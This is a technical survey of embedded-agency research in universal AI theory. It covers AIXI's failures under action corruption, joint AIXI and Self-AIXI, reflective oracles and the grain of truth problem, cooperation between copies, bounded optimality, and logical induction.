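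A natural objection is that the computer could have sensors for the heat from its hardware. A commenter, benjyhirsch, suggested this on the forum post where Soares presented the paper under his username (So8res, 2015, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*). Wyeth (2025) makes a similar reply in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn what goes along with them, including heat. If it has no such control, Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair, and the agent can still learn to predict that it will heat up.

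This reply weakens the example considerably but doesn't explain how an agent should decide when to stop thinking. Wyeth suggests a better version, in which overheating makes the agent's hardware take actions the agent didn't intend. A simpler case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its memory.

Suppose the robot can work in a safe room for a reward of 0.5 or enter a radioactive one. In the radioactive room, cleaning gives a reward of 1 and knocking over a barrel gives 0. Radiation makes the robot knock over the barrel 60 percent of the time, whatever it has calculated. Entering the radioactive room therefore gives an average reward of 0.4, so the robot should stay in the safe room.

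AIXI's history contains the actions the robot actually took. After 100 visits, it shows about 40 cleanings that each earned 1 and 60 overturned barrels that each earned 0. AIXI correctly learns that cleaning earns a reward and knocking over barrels doesn't. It plans to clean next time, so it values the next visit at 1 and goes back in. More visits don't help, because AIXI doesn't use its past actions as evidence about its future ones. A radiation sensor doesn't help either, because AIXI assumes it will choose its next action correctly however high the reading is.

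Wyeth calls this problem action corruption, and describes a repair that he and Hutter invented, hardened AIXI. At each step, this agent works out again which actions it would have chosen in the past, and uses those in place of the recorded ones. On this reckoning, the robot chose to clean 100 times and was rewarded 40 times, so the corruption looks like part of the environment. If $f(a'\mid h,a)$ is the probability that radiation turns the chosen action $a$ into $a'$, the agent faces the environment

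$$\mu_f(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{a'}f(a'\mid h,a)\,\mu(e\mid h,a').$$

Here $\mu_f$ gives cleaning a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.4, so the robot learns to stay in the safe room.

The robot has to survive some corruption to learn about it. It could learn from radiation that flips a few bits, but an anvil would destroy it the first time, so it could learn to avoid anvils only if milder accidents had already taught it what damage does. The repair also assumes that the agent can calculate its past choices exactly. A real approximation that gets more computing power might calculate different choices from the ones it made earlier and mistake the difference for corruption.

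### A trader who reads the robot's code

Soares had earlier made a related case against AIXItl in an online forum. In the game Soares described, a robot carrying $1 meets a trader carrying $100. The trader will swap only after reading the robot's memory and finding a simple program that is certain to hand over the dollar. A short program written for the game gets the $100, but a robot running AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because AIXItl controls the robot's output but not the memory that holds its own code.

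Some commenters blamed the way AIXItl was connected to the robot. One proposed letting AIXItl output a complete program, which the robot would run once before restoring AIXItl from a backup. The robot could then write whatever program the trader wanted to see. Soares's general answer was that if an agent's output can overwrite its code, the proofs about AIXItl no longer apply to it. The backup partly answers this objection because AIXItl survives, but its proposer conceded that AIXItl would not control the backup. Another trader could set conditions on the backup itself.

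A second objection was that people also can't rewrite their brains at will or stop giving off heat. Soares replied that this was no reason to exempt an ideal agent.

One commenter argued that AIXI's mixture includes programs that simulate a robot much like the one AIXI runs on, so it should be able to learn any fact about its hardware that a person could. The same commenter later recognized a limit. Such a simulation can trace how damage to the robot affects its sensors, but not how it affects its actions, because AIXI supplies those itself at every step.

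By the end, the two sides agreed on more than they had expected. Nobody defended AIXI's guarantees for worlds where a mistake can be permanent, and Soares argued only that AIXItl, once it is inside a world, is not superior to every other agent with the same limits on length and time. The critics were right that a game in which a stranger reads the agent's code is contrived, but the radioactive room example doesn't involve anyone reading the code.

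### Joint AIXI

A more direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, analyses an agent of this kind, called joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so each hypothesis has to predict the actions too. Its probability for the next percept is

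$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

The universal prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so conditioning on an action never means dividing by zero, even if the agent is almost sure it won't take that action.

In joint AIXI, an action changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose the agent can pull a left or a right lever, and two hypotheses have equal weight. The first gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent will pull left and predicts a reward of 1 whichever lever it pulls. The second gives a probability of 0.1 that it will pull left and predicts a reward of 0 either way. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either lever. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from left and 0.1 from right, because pulling left is evidence for the first hypothesis. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

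Joint AIXI's mixture contains only distributions that programs can approximate from below, and none of them generates its own actions. The source of its history is therefore outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Their test world has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the last action. A person would see the rule after a few tries. Using a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never converges to this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct reward is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

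Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because, whatever the actions are, its mixture gives the true series of rewards at least a fixed minimum probability, as in the proof of Solomonoff's bound. Joint AIXI's mixture has no such minimum.

Normalising the universal prior changes the result. This means dividing its probabilities for the next symbol by their total, which is below 1 because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised prior learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. The probability it assigns to the true next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

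The copying world is deterministic, so both theorems apply to it, and together they show why Joint AIXI fails there. Suppose the original mixture assigns the correct reward a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving the remaining 0.099 unassigned. After normalisation, the correct reward has a probability of about 0.999. Joint AIXI therefore learns that the wrong reward won't come, but it fails because it keeps expecting that there may be no next percept.

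Several questions remain open.

- Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence of actions. That sequence can't be computable, but joint AIXI's own choices presumably aren't either, so this doesn't rule it out.
- The positive theorem covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.
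- The theorem says nothing about how fast the mixture learns, whereas Solomonoff's bound limits the total error.
- Both results are about predicting percepts. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI learns to act well in reasonable environments.

They also describe a mixture that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, then scores it only on its percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives any series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does, so it can't fail in the copying world.

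### Whether to trust one's later choices

Joint AIXI would still enter the radioactive room. It predicts its own actions, but it plans as AIXI does, by taking a maximum over each later action, and so assumes that it will clean.

Wyeth therefore proposes an agent that maximises only over its current action and predicts its later actions as it would any other event. After enough visits, it expects to knock over the barrel 60 percent of the time, so it values entering at 0.4 and stays in the safe room. Wyeth gives the agent a reflective oracle so that it can learn to predict its own behaviour.

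This agent has a new weakness, which Wyeth shows with an example called "sink or swim". The agent is on an island and wants to reach another one. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to swim. If its initial estimate is 40 percent, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim.

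The same habit keeps the agent out of both the radioactive room and the water, and Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that trusted itself enough might do well in both cases. Wyeth published a proof that sufficient self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal in deterministic environments, but later found an error in the proof and marked the theorem as broken.

All these repairs deal with a world that interferes with the agent's actions, but they still assume unlimited computation. Wyeth no longer believes that AIXI theory can directly address limits on computation, though studying approximations of AIXI might help.

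### A world that runs the agent

Another approach starts with the world and puts the agent inside it. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits them in time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that it still relies on a superintelligent designer outside the world who chooses an agent to put into it.

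The big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to learn a fixed best solution and should keep adapting. Researchers often model this by limiting the agent's memory or computing time. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the limit follows instead from the agent's place in the world.

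The world must be able to run any algorithm, and the same local rule must apply everywhere in it. Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of live and dead cells, meets both conditions. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An agent in this world is a finite patch of cells, and the rule that updates all the other cells also runs the agent.

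The next state of a 10-by-10 patch of cells depends on its own 100 cells and the 44 cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the patch is an agent and those 44 cells are its input, it interacts with the rest of the grid through an ordinary loop of observations and actions. AIXI's boundary can therefore exist inside a world, as a special case. But if only 20 of the 44 cells count as input, the other 24 can change the agent's interior without passing through its senses, as radiation does to the robot.

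The patch can be in at most $2^{100}$ states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps, so it can't produce any pattern with a longer period. Adding cells raises this limit but never removes it, because the grid has no end. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent can grow larger than its environment, and AIXI has no such limit.

Lewandowski and colleagues note two further restrictions on what the agent can sense. An agent is built from many cells, so it generally can't sense the world in full detail. One step of the agent may also take many updates of the grid, so it can miss events in between.

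To show that such an agent should never stop learning, they give it a goal called interactivity. Write $b_{\text{past}}$ and $b_{\text{future}}$ for the agent's past and future inputs and outputs. Interactivity is

$$K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future when it is given the past. Suppose the future behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe on its own. If it takes 100 bits given the past, interactivity is 900. Random behaviour scores about 0, because the past doesn't help to describe it. Endless repetition of a simple pattern also scores low, since that never took many bits to describe.

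The paper's theorems state that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best score. The argument for the first limit assumes that the agent generates the behaviour by itself, which seems too strong when the inputs come from outside. A world that kept replaying a random recording of a million bits would give even a tiny agent a high score. The limit is more convincing when the agent observes only its own actions.

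The experiments use that setting. No program computes $K$, so Lewandowski and colleagues replaced it with prediction error. They rewarded the agent for behaviour that a predictor could anticipate if it kept learning but not if it stopped. Networks with only linear layers kept their scores up, and adding layers raised them considerably. Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. None of the networks had more than four layers, and the researchers note that instability in the training method may explain part of the difference.

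The theorem about continual learning depends on this choice of goal. An agent that maximises reward in a simple part of a big world might learn all it needs and then stop learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviours, including those that earn the most reward.

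## Agents that can model themselves and each other

If two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment. No program computes AIXI's choices, so neither agent's mixture of computable environments includes a world that contains the other. Hutter's convergence results guarantee that AIXI can learn to predict any computable opponent, but they don't apply when the opponent is another AIXI.

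### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already run into this difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might follow and always makes the best reply to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone, if every player's prior gives some weight, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes the definition to allow gains of up to ε.

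The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players whose priors cover that class. Small classes that meet this condition are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a class for the repeated game in which each strategy cooperates until a set time, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects an opponent from this class does best with a strategy from the same class. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

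Adding the missing replies to a class may not repair it. If we add the first player's best reply to the strategies that the second player considers, the second player's beliefs change, and its own best reply may change too. The first player then has to consider this new reply, which may change the first player's best reply again. Allowing every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give positive weight to them all. The class of computable strategies is too small, because the best reply to a mixture of all of them may be uncomputable.

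### How a reflective oracle avoids contradiction

The solution uses an imaginary device from *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number $p$, and returns whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The program may use random bits and consult the same oracle. A halting oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs, because programs that consult it have their own halting problem, which only a stronger oracle could solve.

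For programs that output either 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules.

- If the probability of a 1 is above $p$, it answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is above $1-p$, it answers no.
- In all other cases, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The obvious problem is a program that queries its own behavior and then does the opposite. For example, it could query whether its probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

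1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0. The oracle should then have answered no.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1. The oracle should then have answered yes.
3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. Neither of the first two rules applies, so a random answer is allowed.

No other mix of answers works. If the oracle answered yes 40 percent of the time, the program would output 1 with a probability of 60 percent, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Changing the question doesn't let the program contradict the oracle. If the program queries the oracle about whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, the oracle can answer yes 70 percent of the time, and the program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.3.

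The third rule also covers programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.8. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which makes the oracle switch from yes to no at a single point between 0.5 and 0.8, such as 0.6. Other programs can then treat this one as if it output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. They can find the switching point to within a thousandth by asking ten questions, each of which halves the remaining range.

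These answers aren't enough to tell whether a program halts, because a program that runs forever can have the same switching point as one that halts. Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem.

They also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all questions and builds a table of answers. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm runs each program in the table for $k$ steps and checks whether the answers break the rules. If it can't extend a table without breaking them, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the answers converge.

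### An agent on the same level as its worlds

Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's hypothesis class with all the environments that programs can compute using one fixed reflective oracle. The weighted average of these environments is also in the class, because the oracle assigns the probabilities that programs leave unassigned when they fail to halt.

The best policy for this average is also computable with the oracle. The remaining obstacle is ties between actions, which Leike and colleagues handle by writing a program that outputs 1 with probability

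$$\tfrac12\big[V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1\big],$$

where $V$ is the value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent pulls left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

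The agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain other agents of the same kind. With a suitable oracle, every environment in the agent's class is limit computable, and the class still includes every computable environment. Leike points out that such an agent has a grain of truth, meaning its prior gives the true environment a positive probability, even in a world with other Bayesian agents of equal power.

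### When learning players reach an equilibrium

Whether these agents learn to play well against each other depends on what they know at the start.

| Players | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed planners | The game and each other's strategies | An exact Nash equilibrium exists |
| Bayesian players | The rules of a repeated game in which they see every move | Play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium |
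| Bayesian players | Neither the game nor the other players | Play may never approach one |
| Thompson samplers | Neither the game nor the other players | Each player's strategy almost certainly comes within ε of the best reply |

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players learn to play much as they would in an equilibrium, which is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise. If the players care almost only about the current round, they come to choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. The 2016 paper had said that this convergence followed from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but had not constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs. It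 had also unnecessarily required all players to know that the others were Bayesian.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but both have dogmatic priors in favour of their habits, so neither ever departs from them.

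Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, explores enough to overcome such priors. When all players use it in a computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of its best reply goes to 1 as play continues. The players don't have to know at the start that the others exist. The theorem requires prior weights that add up to 1, since otherwise a player could fail to draw a hypothesis. The players may stay wrong about situations that never arise.

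These results are consistent with earlier proofs that rational players can't learn to predict each other, although the two seem to conflict. John Nachbar showed that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. The reflective class meets three. The fourth requires that, for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions that the random one might also take. The reflective class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, at each step $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th program on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each one at some point takes an action that this strategy would not take at that step.

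Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a different argument, in which the payoffs in matching pennies are shifted by tiny random amounts. The two options then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players have no reason to randomise. But a player who doesn't randomise is easy to exploit once the opponent has learned to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow shifts by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also fill in the probabilities that unfinished programs leave open so that the two options have exactly equal value.

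This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the theorem harder to apply to real players. The players reach equilibrium because a single reflective oracle adjusts all their beliefs until they are consistent with each other. Many such oracles exist, and players with different ones could disagree about the same program. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify a shared oracle for separate players. They suggest that sharing one might be reasonable for members of a common culture, and they consider it sensible for an agent that predicts itself.

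### Self-AIXI and the cost of self-doubt

An agent that can predict its own actions may not need to plan. AIXI searches through all its possible later actions and repeats the search after every percept. Game-playing programs such as MuZero avoid much of this work by training a network to predict which moves their own search will choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, that relies on this kind of prediction as much as possible.

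Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi$. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture of policies that the agent might be following, and the agent updates it on its own actions. Its choice after history $h$ is

$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent improves only its current action, but each improvement becomes part of its history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict further improvements.

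In the "sink or swim" example, staying on the island was worth 0.5, reaching the next island was worth 1, and drowning was worth 0. If Self-AIXI assigns a 60 percent probability to swimming once it jumps, it values jumping at 0.6, so it jumps. Once it is in the water, swimming is better than drowning, so it swims. The next time it faces such a choice, $\zeta$ assigns a higher probability to swimming, so the agent values jumping more than before.

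An agent that starts below 50 percent never jumps, although it has the right beliefs about the water and is wrong only about itself.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI goes to zero. The theorem needs two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using reflective oracles.

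The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns how far the agent expects to fall short of the best policy. It limits how much larger this shortfall can be after actions the agent doesn't take than after those it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average shortfall can be only about 1 percent larger. Catt and colleagues expect the assumption to hold except in exotic cases. Wyeth uses the sink or swim example, suggested by a forum user called Diffractor, to argue that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", because the agent would have to know that it will swim before it has ever jumped. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for any particular choice of policies and environments.

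Wyeth's self-trust theorem would have replaced this assumption with a more transparent one, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* instead makes the agent act at random with a small probability $\tau$. The paper's proof for its own agent then applies to Self-AIXI almost unchanged, and shows without the second assumption that Self-AIXI eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible value. The agent on the island will eventually jump, but it also acts at random in the water. With $\tau=0.01$ and two possible actions, it has a 0.5 percent chance of choosing to sink at each step.

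Catt and colleagues also tested a practical version, which predicts with context trees as MC-AIXI does. It outperformed a planning agent in three of five environments and matched it in the other two. These tests suggest that self-prediction can save computation, but they don't show whether the assumption holds.

### Playing against a copy

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself and about its environment separately, so its own actions give it no evidence about the world. This can waste information, because two AI systems built from the same base model will often behave alike, as will animals that share genes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, describes agents that can use such similarities. Each hypothesis they consider specifies a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour.

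Like joint AIXI, these agents treat their own actions as evidence, but their hypothesis class is wide enough to contain their own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with either a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor, a new construction that they prove exists. The inductor is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

The clearest consequence is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent gives a probability $s$ to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy of it, and believes that an unrelated opponent would cooperate with probability $c$. With the payoffs above,

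$$\text{cooperating is worth } 2s+2(1-s)c,\qquad \text{defecting is worth } 1+2(1-s)c.$$

The difference is $2s-1$, so the agent cooperates if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which two identical agents care only about the current round and don't know at first that they are identical. Suppose each starts with $s=0.15$, and an unrelated opponent has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents defect in the first round. Because a copy was certain to make the same move and an unrelated opponent had only an even chance of doing so, $s$ rises to 0.26. Two more rounds of mutual defection raise it to 0.41 and then 0.59. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on.

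This outcome depends on the prior. If 30 percent of unrelated opponents would keep defecting forever against a defector, mutual defection can never raise $s$ above 0.37, and the two copies never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours cooperation, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that the universal prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

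Many philosophers would object to this reasoning. An agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link isn't causal. Their agents follow evidential decision theory, so against an exact copy they cooperate and each earn 2 instead of 1.

A Nash equilibrium can't describe this kind of cooperation, because it assumes that the other players' strategies would stay the same if one player changed its own. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium.

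- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent makes the best choice given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens.
- In an embedded equilibrium, all agents also agree on what would follow if one of them acted differently. They derive this from a shared distribution over the universes that are possible, given how the agents are related.

They prove that their agents approach the subjective kind in repeated games where everyone sees every move, if each agent has a grain of truth and gives every finite history nonzero probability. Reaching the second kind requires additional conditions.

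The subjective kind of equilibrium puts few limits on what agents may believe. Two unrelated players could cooperate forever because each wrongly believes that if it defected, the other would defect at the same moment. As long as neither defects, neither gets evidence against this belief, just as the dogmatic agent gets no evidence about the lever it never pulls. The embedded equilibrium avoids such mistakes only if the shared distribution is right, and the theory takes that distribution as given.

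Wyeth found that, with reflective oracles, the choice between separate and joint beliefs makes surprisingly little difference to what an agent can learn. Each mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A fixed factor in the prior matters less and less for prediction as evidence accumulates, but in the prisoner's dilemma above, a difference of this kind still decided whether the two copies ever began to cooperate.

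### Self-reference without limits on computation

Reflective oracles remove the contradiction that kept AIXI out of its own hypothesis class, but they don't solve every problem of self-reference. An agent still has to decide how far to trust its later choices. Wyeth also leaves open what happens when such an agent reads its own code. It could become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to judge the alternatives by conditioning on events it considers nearly impossible.

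All these agents still have unlimited computation. Reflective AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, and its formula doesn't penalize the use of time or memory. AIXItl strictly limits its programs' length and running time but cannot represent itself as part of the world. The two defects are separable, since researchers have reduced each without reducing the other. Wyeth argues that some problems of embedded agents, such as an environment that alters the agent's code, have little to do with limits on computation.

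He also sees a risk in studying them separately. Any agent inside a computable world has limited computing power, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might describe nothing that could exist. One could treat an unlimited agent as the limit of agents with more and more computing power, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its world's. The limit-computable oracle doesn't remove this difficulty. A real machine would have to stop the search for consistent answers at some stage $k$, and the next stage might change answers it had already acted on.

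## Agents designed for limited computation

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict its own choices, but the agent still has unlimited computation. This assumption makes AIXI impossible to build. A more serious objection is that it lets AIXI avoid decisions every real agent must make: what to think about, when to stop thinking, what to store, when to use a calculator, and how to bet on a mathematical fact it hasn't worked out yet.

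### What thinking is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward of 1. Its first guess is right 60 percent of the time, so acting now has an expected reward of 0.6. A long calculation would make it right 80 percent of the time, so thinking first is worth 0.8 minus the value of the time, energy or opportunities lost to the calculation.

| Cost of thinking | Think first | Act now | Better choice |
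|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Think |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Think |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Act |

AIXI is always in the top row, where computation carries no penalty. More computation can't lower an agent's expected reward there, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop. In the other rows, it does. If a second calculation would raise its accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, it should do the calculation only if the penalty is less than 0.05.

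The agent usually doesn't know these numbers in advance, and estimating them also takes work. Suppose we deduct 0.05 for that work. If the deduction for thinking is 0.10, the agent estimates, thinks and ends up with 0.65, which is still better than the 0.60 it would get by acting at once. If the deduction for thinking is 0.25, the agent estimates, decides to act and ends up with 0.55, so it would have done better to act at once. It could first try to work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that would take work too, and the same problem would recur at every further level.

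### Knowing what follows from what one knows

Unlimited computation also gives an agent logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat this as a defect in the standard theory of belief. They imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, which only an observation can settle. We may also be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation, in which case we can find the answer just by thinking.

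Probability theory allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. By its rules, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

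People don't reason this way. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson observes that someone can know that 43 × 37 = 1591 without knowing the prime factors of 1591. He suggests that when we say we know such answers, we mean that we know how to work them out. A person who is asked whether 432,150 is prime may find the question hard until they notice that the number ends in 0.

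A logically omniscient agent also never comes up with a new hypothesis. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's laws don't explain. When Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, they counted the old observations as strong evidence for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian would have had general relativity among its hypotheses from the start and raised its weight as each observation came in. AIXI works like this, so it can't model how a scientist with limited time should look for a theory.

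### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in 1995, called bounded optimality. Instead of asking for the best action in each situation, it asks for the best program that a particular machine can run:

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal L_M}V(\ell,M,E),$$

where $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the expected reward when $M$ runs program $\ell$ in environment $E$. The formula has no separate charge for computation. The world keeps moving while the machine calculates, so a slow program loses reward by acting late.

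For example, suppose a parcel reaches a sorting robot every two seconds. A quick program takes one second per parcel and sorts 70 percent correctly. A careful program takes three seconds and sorts 95 percent correctly, but it has time for only two thirds of the parcels, so it correctly sorts about 63 percent of the total. The quick program is better on this machine, but on a machine twice as fast, the careful program can handle every parcel and is better. If computation time were ignored, the careful program would look better on both machines.

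This standard also ends the regress in which an agent must think about whether to think. The designer compares whole programs by their results. The best one may think a little, a lot or not at all, and it doesn't have to justify each step of its thinking with a further calculation.

Russell and Subramanian constructed programs of this kind for simple machines and tasks, including a model of automated mail sorting. They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. One way to meet it when the deadline is unknown is to run programs designed for 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on in turn. If the deadline comes after 100 seconds, the robot can use the answer from the 32-second program. The last finished program always had at least a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast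 makes up for the lost time.

A bounded-optimal agent never needs more computation than its machine has, but finding its program can take far more. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits. The designer also has to know the environment or have a prior over environments. Wyeth thinks a complete theory of limited agents would have to supply something like the best program for each size of machine, and that even an approximate solution would probably solve AI in practice.

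### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues address the narrower problem of what to believe about unfinished calculations. Their reasoner assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process adds to a list of proved theorems. They treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents.

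The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. An efficient trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Each day, we value the trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

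Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than \$5. By day 1,000 the trader has paid \$500 for shares worth \$1,000. The profit keeps growing, so the price has to rise.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If exactly one of two statements is true and a share of each costs 60 cents, selling one share of each brings in \$1.20 and costs \$1 later. A trader could exploit prices that allowed this repeatedly, so a logical inductor learns that the two probabilities should add up to 1, possibly long before it can tell which statement is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same criterion, gives the general argument. If an efficient program can find a pattern in logic that the prices don't reflect, a trader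 can use that program to profit, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

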